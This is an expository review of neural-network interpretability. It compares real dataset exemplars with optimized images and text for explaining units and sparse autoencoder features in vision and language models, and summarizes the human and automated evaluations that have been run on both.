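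The strongest constraint uses a second network trained to generate realistic images. In a 2016 method by Nguyen and colleagues, the generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. The results have natural colours and whole objects, whereas earlier methods often scattered parts of an object across the image. However, a viewer can't easily tell which details the unit requires and which the generator supplied. Physiologists face the same problem when a generator can draw a bright spot on a dark disc only as part of an eye.

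*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from no constraint to very strong constraint, with dataset search at the strong end.

### The case for optimization

In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert argue that optimization separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies those causes. Dataset examples can't do this reliably, because a photograph that contains the cause usually also contains the things that accompany it.

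Suppose a unit responds only to snow, and 90 per cent of the snowy photographs in a dataset also show a wolf. If wolves don't affect which snowy photographs rank highest, the chance that all nine top exemplars show a wolf is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The chance that exactly eight do is also about 39 per cent, and a viewer might dismiss the ninth as an exception. So the exemplars would suggest a wolf detector more than three-quarters of the time. An optimized image need not show a wolf, because adding one would not raise the activation and might lower it by covering some of the snow.

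Looking at more exemplars helps if snow and wolves are only moderately correlated. If 90 per cent of the snowy photographs have wolves, the chance that 25 exemplars all show a wolf is only 7 per cent. But the chance rises to 78 per cent if 99 per cent of the photographs have wolves.

An optimized image can still include an accompanying object if the unit responds to it. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, optimized images for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells came with arms attached. The network had probably learned from photographs in which someone was lifting the weights. The optimized images are useful evidence about the network because dataset examples with arms would not have shown whether the arms mattered. This advantage depends on constraining the optimization only weakly, since a generator that has learned from photographs of wolves in snow may add a wolf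 even when the unit responds only to snow.

Optimization can also produce images that researchers do not already have. Nguyen and colleagues note that a dataset may not contain the images that would reveal what a unit does, and that researchers may not have access to a network's training images. Optimization can also answer questions for which no dataset exists. For example, *Feature Visualization* describes optimizing an image for two neurons at once, and finding how an image would have to change to activate an additional neuron.

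In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) give an example of optimization making a feature easier to identify. They studied sparse autoencoder features in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The exemplars for one feature shared no object or texture, but the optimized images consistently showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The exemplars turned out to be composed along the same diagonal. The researchers concluded that the feature responds to diagonal composition, which would have been hard to see from the exemplars alone. They did not test this with new images that varied only in composition.

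The optimized images raised this feature's activation to between 7 and 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. Such results are common. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* describes a 2026 experiment on a model that predicts human brain activity, in which an optimized stimulus activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. Very high activations show that the search worked, but they also lie outside the unit's normal range, so the unit's behaviour there may not be a good guide to its behaviour on photographs.

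### The case for exemplars

Exemplars show how the unit behaves on real inputs. If the dataset resembles the images the network will process in use, a strongly activating photograph is a case that could occur. Photographs are also easy to interpret because people are used to them. In the snow example, an optimized image might contain only a grainy white texture, which a viewer could take for sand, salt or static. Nine photographs would at least show that the unit has something to do with winter landscapes.

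Exemplars are also intelligible without a penalty, random shifts or a generator. Borowski and colleagues describe the concern that optimized images are partly art and engineering, since people choose the constraints that make them look good. The total variation example justifies this concern, because it shows that a reasonable constraint can change which pattern scores highest. Collecting exemplars also involves choices, such as the dataset and the ranking rule, but those choices can't create a pattern that was not in any photograph. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people also predicted a network's activations more accurately from exemplars than from optimized images.

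A third advantage of dataset examples is their variety. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that optimization generally produces one extremely positive or very negative example, whereas a dataset contains examples at every level of activation. Borowski and colleagues mention a related criticism, that optimized images may miss features that produce only 70 per cent of the maximum activation. Displays of the top nine dataset examples have the same weakness, but a researcher can correct it by adding lower-ranked images.

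Lower-ranked images can also help with the snow and wolf problem. If photographs of wolves on grass barely activate the unit, wolves can't be the cause. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much weakly activating images help. They gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, example images for a feature and asked which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. The two photographs were similar overall but activated it to very different degrees. For one network's features on bird photographs, the model chose correctly 66.3 per cent of the time with strongly activating examples alone, and 73.0 per cent when it also had weakly activating ones. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 74.7 to 76.9 per cent.

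This answers part of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's argument, because contrasting photographs can separate what causes a feature to activate from what usually appears with it, without optimization. But the dataset must contain the right photographs. To separate wolves from snow, for example, it must show each without the other. Gu and colleagues found that exemplars remained ambiguous for some features. Two features could activate on nearly identical images, and in the same regions, even though one represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

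### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Gu and colleagues say that dataset examples are now the usual way to interpret the features of sparse autoencoders in vision networks. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) say that activation maximization has made limited progress in recent years, partly because its images are often hard to interpret.

The older methods are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies a method close to the 2017 one to sparse autoencoder features. It starts from noise, penalizes total variation and extreme pixel values, and makes random changes to the image. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method alongside exemplars. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) also use both kinds of evidence, showing heatmaps on photographs and MACO images for features that several networks share. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via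 Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize groups of neurons.

Much of the new work tries to keep optimized images close to natural ones. VITAL optimizes an image so that its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of a unit's top exemplars, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. If a channel typically has values of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in the exemplars, an image that repeats one motif everywhere and produces 5, 5, 5 and 5 is a poor match. This discourages the repeated patterns common in older optimized images.

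An image optimized to match a unit's exemplars would also copy their irrelevant content. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, which should remove a background such as the grass behind an animal. The result depends on the quality of that estimate. In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's images received better ratings than MACO's. For units inside the network, though, participants rated how well an image matched the unit's exemplars, which favours a method that uses exemplars as its target.

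Other methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DiG-IN* (2023) and *Diffexplainer* (2024) were early examples. DEXTER searches for a prompt that makes a diffusion model generate strongly activating images, so it needs no dataset and produces a description as well as an image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* objects that many features are too fine-grained to express in a prompt.

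*A Distributional View* proposes EnergyDPS, which guides the diffusion model with the unit's activation instead of a prompt. It aims to show a range of typical images rather than a single peak, because the peak of a distribution can be unlike almost everything in it. For example, if every pixel of a noise image varies around grey according to a bell curve, the single most probable image is uniform grey, but practically no sample looks like that. EnergyDPS draws samples from

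*q*(**x**) ∝ *p*(**x**) × exp(*βa*(**x**))

where *p*(**x**) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model and *β* sets the strength of the guidance. Images that activate the unit become more common, and implausible images stay rare.

The researchers compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision network, at roughly equal activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95. The ratings measure clarity, and a clear set of images can still be misleading.

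The snow and wolf example shows how that could happen. The factor exp(*βa*(**x**)) depends only on the activation, so it does not change the proportion of wolves among images that activate the unit equally. If 90 per cent of the snowy images that the diffusion model would naturally produce contain wolves, 90 per cent of the EnergyDPS images will too. The method can draw any number of new images, but it reproduces the correlation that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wanted optimization to remove. *A Distributional View* acknowledges the related limitation that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural evidence that matters to the network.

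Szokalski and Modrzejewski use a weaker constraint. They start from an image that Stable Diffusion generates with the feature turned up, then modify it by gradient ascent with penalties and random changes. Without this starting image, the search produced only noise. Some of the final image's appearance may therefore come from the starting image.

Gu and colleagues edit photographs rather than generate images from scratch. They raise or lower one feature in the network's representation of a photograph, then use a decoder to turn the result back into an image. Most of the scene stays the same, so comparing the versions shows what changes with the feature. For the snow unit, the snow should thicken or thin while the wolf stays unchanged. Adding these edited images to the strongly and weakly activating examples raised accuracy on bird photographs from 73.0 to 74.8 per cent but lowered it slightly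 on ImageNet, from 76.9 to 76.2. Adding the weakly activating photographs, which require no decoder, had helped more on both datasets.

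## What comparisons of dataset examples and optimized images have found

In 2021, Borowski and colleagues published an experiment measuring how well optimized images help people understand a unit. They included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised to find that the photographs helped more. Most later comparisons use some version of this experiment.

### Predicting which photograph a unit prefers

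The network was GoogLeNet, and each unit was a whole channel, with its activation averaged over all positions. Participants saw two query photographs, one of the images that activated the unit most and one of those that activated it least. The queries appeared between reference images, nine that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The references were either photographs from ImageNet or images optimized with the 2017 recipe. Participants chose the query they thought would activate the unit strongly, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and learned the right answer.

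In the first experiment, ten participants were right in 92 per cent of trials with photographs as references and in 82 per cent with optimized images. Without references they were right in close to 50 per cent, so optimized images helped, but less than photographs. When participants answered correctly, they were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs and much more often highly confident. Photographs worked better in most layers of the network, and even for units that the researchers had picked because their optimized images looked easy to interpret.

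A second experiment with 23 participants compared ways of presenting the references. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 per cent for a photograph and about 65 per cent for an optimized image. With the full set of 18 references, it was 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for optimized images. This gap of 19 points compares with 10 points in the first experiment, which also used the full set, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it.

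Some participants found the optimized images intuitive, others couldn't connect them to any concept they knew, and a few said the images were exhausting to interpret.

### Whether the test favoured photographs

One objection is that the queries were also photographs, which gave photographic references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of optimized images consider the images' independence from natural photographs a strength, because it should let them capture more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the images should also help people predict responses to photographs.

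This is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour on ordinary images, but it is a less convincing reply to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, whose argument was about identifying causes. In the example of the unit that responds only to snow, a participant who sees exemplars with wolves may conclude that the unit detects wolves, and then choose whichever query contains one. If 90 per cent of the strongly activating queries contain a wolf and the weakly activating queries never do, this participant is right in 90 per cent of trials and guesses in the rest, for a score of 95 per cent. Someone who sees an optimized image of grainy white texture and takes it for sand could easily score lower, even though sand is closer than wolves to what the unit detects.

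The task therefore measures how well people predict activations when a cause appears with the features that usually accompany it. An experimenter has to change the image to find out whether people know which feature is the cause.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly.

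People who know what causes a unit to activate should do better on this task. For the snow unit, the square that reduces the unit's activation more would cover snow, while the other might cover the wolf. A participant who believed that the unit detected wolves would wrongly choose the copy with the visible wolf.

Each of the five conditions had fifty online participants. Without reference images, they were right in 60 per cent of trials. With optimized images they were right in about 67 per cent, and results were much the same with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't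 explain the low scores. Simply choosing the copy whose main object was still visible would have scored 63 per cent without any references.

The result is evidence against the claim that optimized images help people understand causes better, but it is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of picture are equally good. References of any kind added only about seven points, and the margins of error were three to five points, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds. Zimmermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limited how precisely they could cover the relevant part of an image. A square large enough to hide a dog's eye may hide much of its face as well.

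### Larger and newer networks

Researchers had developed the 2017 recipe largely on GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. A larger network might be easier to interpret, because it has more units and so each is less likely to respond to several unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine networks that ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

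They again asked people to choose between two whole photographs. At least 63 online participants judged 84 randomly chosen units from each network, and about 30 people saw each unit. With exemplars as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. No network did better than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored slightly worse. Networks that classified images more accurately were no easier to interpret.

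Exemplars were more helpful than optimized images in every network for which the researchers had both. They had no optimized images for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them. For a network trained to resist adversarial changes, optimized images were significantly more helpful than for its standard version, but exemplars were still far better.

The comparison may have put optimized images at somewhat of a disadvantage. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network, but otherwise used a procedure designed for GoogLeNet. Fel and colleagues developed MACO because that procedure worked poorly on larger networks. The 2023 results therefore show that exemplars outperformed the optimized images then in common use, but not how they compare with newer ones.

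In a further test on two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme query photographs with less extreme ones, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. In a collection of a million images, 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly than that. Accuracy fell sharply with exemplars and came close to chance with optimized images. With exemplars, it fell further when the queries came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The references had not changed, so people had learned to recognize the images that activate a unit most without learning much about the rest.

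This test could have been unfair if the top images activated the unit for a different reason than the other images. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate group of extreme activations but found that activations tapered off smoothly. That makes a separate cause less likely, although two causes with overlapping activations can also produce a smooth distribution.

### Choosing by elimination

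The most recent large study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), points out that a flaw in the two-photograph task lets participants choose by elimination. If all the weakly activating references show the sea and one of the queries does too, the other query is probably the right answer, and a participant can choose it without knowing what activates the unit.

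To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which contain almost no information about what strongly activates the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, so ResNet-50 seemed slightly easier to interpret. But the transformer scored more than 26 points above its own baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Subtracting the baselines assumes that people rely on elimination just as much when they have informative references, which may not be true. This change in ranking is still a good reason to distrust differences of a few points between networks.

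Photographs still beat optimized images when Borowski and colleagues also ran their experiment without the weakly activating references, so elimination can't be the whole explanation for the photographs' advantage. It might have contributed, since a weakly activating photograph is easier to match with another photograph than with an optimized image.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the six networks were all vision transformers. Two were trained to classify labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models. The analysis included 377 participants and about 13,400 responses.

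A raw count of correct clicks would favour features that are active over much of the image. The researchers therefore gave a click a score of 50 if the activation there equalled the image's average, and 100 if it was the peak. If 80 per cent of the image is below average, for example, a click at the 90th percentile scores 75, because it is halfway between the 80th percentile, where the average falls, and the 100th.

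| Network | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.49 |
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.52 |
| DINOv3 | foundation model | 79.6 | 0.46 |
| CLIP | foundation model | 79.7 | 0.44 |
| SigLIP | foundation model | 71.4 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | foundation model | 71.0 | 0.43 |

The fairest comparison is with ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models. All four scored lower than ViT-B on both measures. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were, but features active in a small area tended to be easier to understand. Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy, as people were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately.

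So the conclusion that better networks are not easier to interpret also holds for a different task, newer networks and learned features rather than single units. The study does not show whether exemplars or optimized images are more helpful, because every participant saw both, along with heatmaps of where the feature was active in the exemplars.

Other recent experiments have compared optimized images with one another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO in which people saw four optimized images for one of a network's output classes and predicted which of two pictures the network would favour. Görgün and colleagues asked participants to name the class that an optimized image represented, without hints. The answers were considerably closer to the correct class for VITAL's images than for those of older methods. They also had a separate network classify the images, and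 it correctly classified 67 per cent of VITAL's images for ResNet-50, 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs.

Newer optimized images may therefore be catching up with exemplars. However, a hidden unit may respond to something that has no name, unlike an output class such as "zebra". Comparing VITAL with exemplars on hidden units, using photographs that show what causes a unit to respond separately from what usually appears with it, would be more informative than either study.

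### Scoring units without people

Human experiments are expensive. The 2023 study cost at least 12,000 dollars and covered only 767 units. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that had been trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

For each query, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating references and to the weakly activating ones. Let these be *a* and *b* for the query that activates the unit strongly, and *c* and *d* for the one that activates it weakly. The evidence for the right answer is

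(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)

If the four values are 0.60, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, the result is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. An S-shaped curve converts the result to a probability of choosing correctly, which is 50 per cent for a result of zero and higher for a positive one. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of queries.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy for individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the human answers allows. The researchers also tested the scores on units that people had not yet judged. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, participants found the high-scoring units much easier than randomly chosen units and the low-scoring units much harder.

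They then used exemplars to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine networks in the human study had been too few to show this relationship clearly. Most of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units, because the best units scored about equally well in every network.

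The same trend appeared within a single network during training. The average score of a ResNet-50 rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell while the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognize. In a first test on sparse autoencoders, they found no systematic gain in interpretability over the original units.

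These scores have the same limits as the task they automate, including that the right answer can be chosen by elimination. They also depend entirely on how similar images look. The snow unit would score well if its exemplars and strongly activating queries all showed wolves, even though the most obvious description, that it responds to wolves, would be wrong. A high score means that people are likely to find a consistent pattern, which may not be the pattern that activates the unit.

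### One measure for networks and brains

A year earlier, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) applied a simpler automated measure to recorded neurons as well as artificial units. The measure was the average similarity between the five images that activated a unit or neuron most. For example, if two images counted as 1 when they showed the same kind of thing and 0 when they didn't, five cats would score 1. Three cats and two cars would score 0.4, because four of the ten pairs match.

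In artificial networks, researchers compared single units with directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. They found the directions by grouping images that produced similar patterns of activity across a whole layer. The top images for a direction usually had more in common than those for a single unit.

They found the same in the brain. One dataset contained the responses of 449 recording sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex to 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. The top images for directions in this activity were easy to describe, such as faces, round objects or keyboard keys, while the top images for single sites were often more mixed. Directions also scored higher than single neurons in a macaque face area, and higher than single points in brain scans of people who had viewed thousands of photographs. In the scans, directions also matched better across people and sessions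 than single points did.

If these results are right, a confusing set of exemplars may mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong thing to describe. This would also be a problem for optimized images, since an image optimized for a neuron that responds to several unrelated features may show only one of them. But the evidence from the brain is preliminary. No person judged the exemplars for the recorded neurons, and a related similarity test had agreed only moderately well with human answers, mostly for early layers of a network. Klindt and colleagues also found that directions scored higher than single units in untrained networks. The difference may therefore come partly from the images and the grouping method rather than from anything the network or brain has learned.

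### Whether both kinds of image take the same path

These studies all measure whether a picture helps an observer, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined how the network itself processes an optimized image. They reasoned that if an image optimized for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

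They tested the output classes of GoogLeNet with images made by the 2017 recipe. For each layer, they correlated the activations produced by a class's optimized image with those produced by photographs of the same class. They then rescaled this correlation so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. For example, if those averages were 0.5 and 0.3, an optimized image with a correlation of 0.35 would score 0.25.

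In the first two-thirds of the network, the scores were roughly zero, meaning that photographs of cats had no more in common with the optimized cat than with photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The scores rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

It may be unreasonable to expect a score of 1. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble one another partly because most contain sky, and an optimized image that showed only what is needed to activate the "aeroplane" output would leave the sky out. But this can hardly explain scores near zero in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. The result is strong evidence that these images reached a high activation through unusual activations in earlier layers. It is less informative about units early in the network, which have fewer layers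 before them, and about newer methods. VITAL, for instance, would probably score higher because it makes an image's activations in earlier layers resemble those of real photographs.

Dataset examples pass the check automatically because they are photographs, but a viewer may still pick out the wrong feature in them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other methods, including dataset examples. Even this combination can mislead viewers, because someone who controls a network can alter it to make either kind of image misleading.

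### How much a maximum reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when an optimized image is guaranteed to be informative. They assumed that the search works perfectly, so a researcher knows which images give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. They then asked how well the researcher can predict the activation for a new image.

A researcher could predict a unit's activation for a new image by always guessing halfway between the unit's minimum and maximum activations. If these are 0 and 10, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images that produce these extremes guarantees a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same two images and activations for which the prediction is off by at least half the range. The researcher also can't be sure of correctly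 predicting whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The result still holds if the researcher knows that the unit's activation never falls when an input rises, or that it is piecewise linear. If the researcher knows a tight enough limit on how fast the activation can change, they can tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the unit's minimum or maximum, but they can't predict it exactly. Exact prediction is guaranteed only in trivial cases, such as when the activation is constant or is a linear function of a single input.

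The images that give a cell's highest and lowest weighted sums show which pixels should be bright and which should be dark, but not how much each one matters. For the imaginary cell from the beginning, with weights of −1, +2 and −1 in each row, the best image is a white line between two black ones, which gives a sum of 12. A second cell with weights of −1.5, +1 and −1.5 in each row has the same best image and also reaches 12. For both cells, the opposite image, a black line between two white ones, gives the lowest sum, −12. Yet a white line on a grey background makes the first cell fire at 60 spikes per second and the second at only 30.

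These proofs concern guarantees, so they don't show that optimized images are usually uninformative. Real units are not arbitrary functions, and Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted activations far better than chance, though they were tested on photographs at the extremes of activation. When Zimmermann and colleagues moved only slightly away from the extremes, accuracy with optimized images almost disappeared, as one would expect if a unit's maximum is a poor guide to the rest of its range.

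Lower-ranked photographs can help fill this gap. A single picture of a white line on grey would be enough to tell the two imaginary cells apart.

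## Real and constructed text in the interpretation of language models

Researchers who interpret language models, the networks behind chatbots, also choose between real and constructed inputs, but these inputs are text instead of images. They rely much more on real text, usually the passages in a large collection that most strongly activate the part of the model being studied.

### Why text is hard to optimize

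A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise a unit's activation. But the changed numbers rarely match any token, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

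Moving to the nearest token afterwards can undo the gain. Suppose each token is a single number, the vocabulary has tokens at 0, 2 and 5, and a unit's activation is 10 at 3, 1 at 2 and 4 at 5. Gradient ascent ends at 3. The nearest token is at 2, where the activation is only 1, although the token at 5 would have given 4. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, describe this as a weakness of earlier attempts. Trying every passage instead is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^56 passages of 12 tokens.

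Hardly any possible token sequences are readable, so a search that only maximizes activation usually produces gibberish. The text Thompson and colleagues found that activated one neuron most strongly was "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent".

### Searching for fluent text

Thompson and colleagues' method looks for the text **t** with the highest value of

*a*(**t**) − *λH*(**t**)

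where *a* is the unit's activation and *H* is the text's average surprise, which is low when a language model would have predicted each token from the ones before it. The penalty has the same role as total variation in images, and *λ* sets its strength. For real passages of 12 tokens, *H* averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat values below 6 as normal.

The search starts with random text and keeps eight candidates, each for a different value of *λ*. It uses the gradient only to estimate which replacement tokens might help, and lists the 512 most promising for each position in a candidate. It then makes 32 variants of each candidate, each with one token replaced, runs all 256 through the model, and keeps the best one for each *λ*. After 300 rounds, which take about 200 seconds, the researcher can choose among texts that range from fluent to strongly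 activating.

Thompson and colleagues optimized text to activate a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The optimized texts also included the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "example f.ie.". These combinations suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and responds more when they occur together. Real text could hardly have shown this, because people seldom write both phrases at once. When the optimized texts were about as predictable as average real text, they produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest-activating passages from a corpus of 500 million tokens.

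The method was unreliable, however. In 60 searches for this neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single search could easily miss what the neuron responds to. The neuron also responded to many texts unrelated to examples at activations below about 5.

A broader comparison used 50 random directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's activations, at each of seven layers. Optimized text activated these directions more strongly than the best passages from 100 million tokens when there was no limit on how strange it could be. When its surprise had to stay below 6, the corpus passages did slightly better. Optimized text is therefore mainly useful for exploring unusual inputs. To study how units behave on ordinary text, a researcher can use a corpus, and a single pass through it provides examples for thousands of units.

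Researchers continue to develop optimized text. *ContextBench* (2025) uses language models to help make strongly activating text more fluent, and *ADAPT* (2026) compares its optimized prompts with dataset search.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Real text can mislead too, because the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different patterns in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that can represent a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of a neuron and found the sentences that produced the highest values in each of four datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical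 events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

Annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the groups for neurons, 82 per cent of the groups for random directions and 14 per cent of the groups of randomly selected sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents a particular concept.

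One cause is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of sentences. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how much a sentence concerns songs and one for how much it concerns dates. In a set of questions, the song score ranges from 0 to 5 and the date score is always 0. In an encyclopedia, the date score ranges from 0 to 5 and the song score is always 0. The top sentences in both datasets have an activation of 5, but those from the questions are all about songs and those from the encyclopedia are all about dates. Neither dataset contains a sentence that scores 5 on both, which would have an activation of 10 and show that the unit responds to both subjects.

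This is the problem of an unrepresentative stimulus ensemble, which Theunissen and colleagues raised for sensory neurons. The evidence from BERT is cleaner than most evidence from animals because the network's weights stayed fixed, so adaptation can't explain the change.

Combining the datasets does not always solve the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets and found that the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, a combined top ten would come entirely from one dataset. They recommend checking each interpretation on several datasets instead.

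A second cause of the patterns in random directions is that BERT represents similar sentences by similar numbers. The sentences at the far end of any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found some stable meanings. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than expected by chance.

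### Features as objects of description

In language models too, many researchers now describe the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. In symbols, a sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations **x** by a sum:

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

Each **d** is one feature's pattern, *f* is that feature's activation, and **b** is a constant. Training favours accurate sums in which nearly every *f* is zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used some autoencoders that had at least 131,000 features for a single layer, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

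Features are active so rarely that the choice of corpus can determine whether a feature has any exemplars. In 10 million tokens of web text, 15 per cent of the features in one large autoencoder were never active. With a corpus closer to the model's training data, the figure was 1 per cent.

### Writing and scoring descriptions automatically

Nobody can read the top passages for every feature. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated procedure. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and kept the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 read these passages with their activations and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation for each token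 of the test passages. Lad and colleagues' work on monkey neurons resembles this procedure.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations for four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, a prediction of 0, 0, 10 and 0 scores 1. A broader description might lead to a prediction of 0, 10, 10 and 0, which scores 0.58.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored low, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. They warned that even these descriptions might fail on text unlike the test passages.

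Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less computation and measure how well a description separates text that activates a feature from text that doesn't. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. People's ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores (Bills and colleagues' measure) and 0.59 with detection scores.

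### How the test text changes the score

Random text is the most natural test, but most of it doesn't activate a given neuron, so a small random sample may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. These scores were higher, though they averaged only 0.147 for the neurons in one layer.

The mixture favours descriptions that fit the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on passages from each tenth of a feature's activation range. Descriptions based only on top passages were concise and good at excluding inactive text, but they often missed weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too broad. Tests on top passages alone would not have shown this difference.

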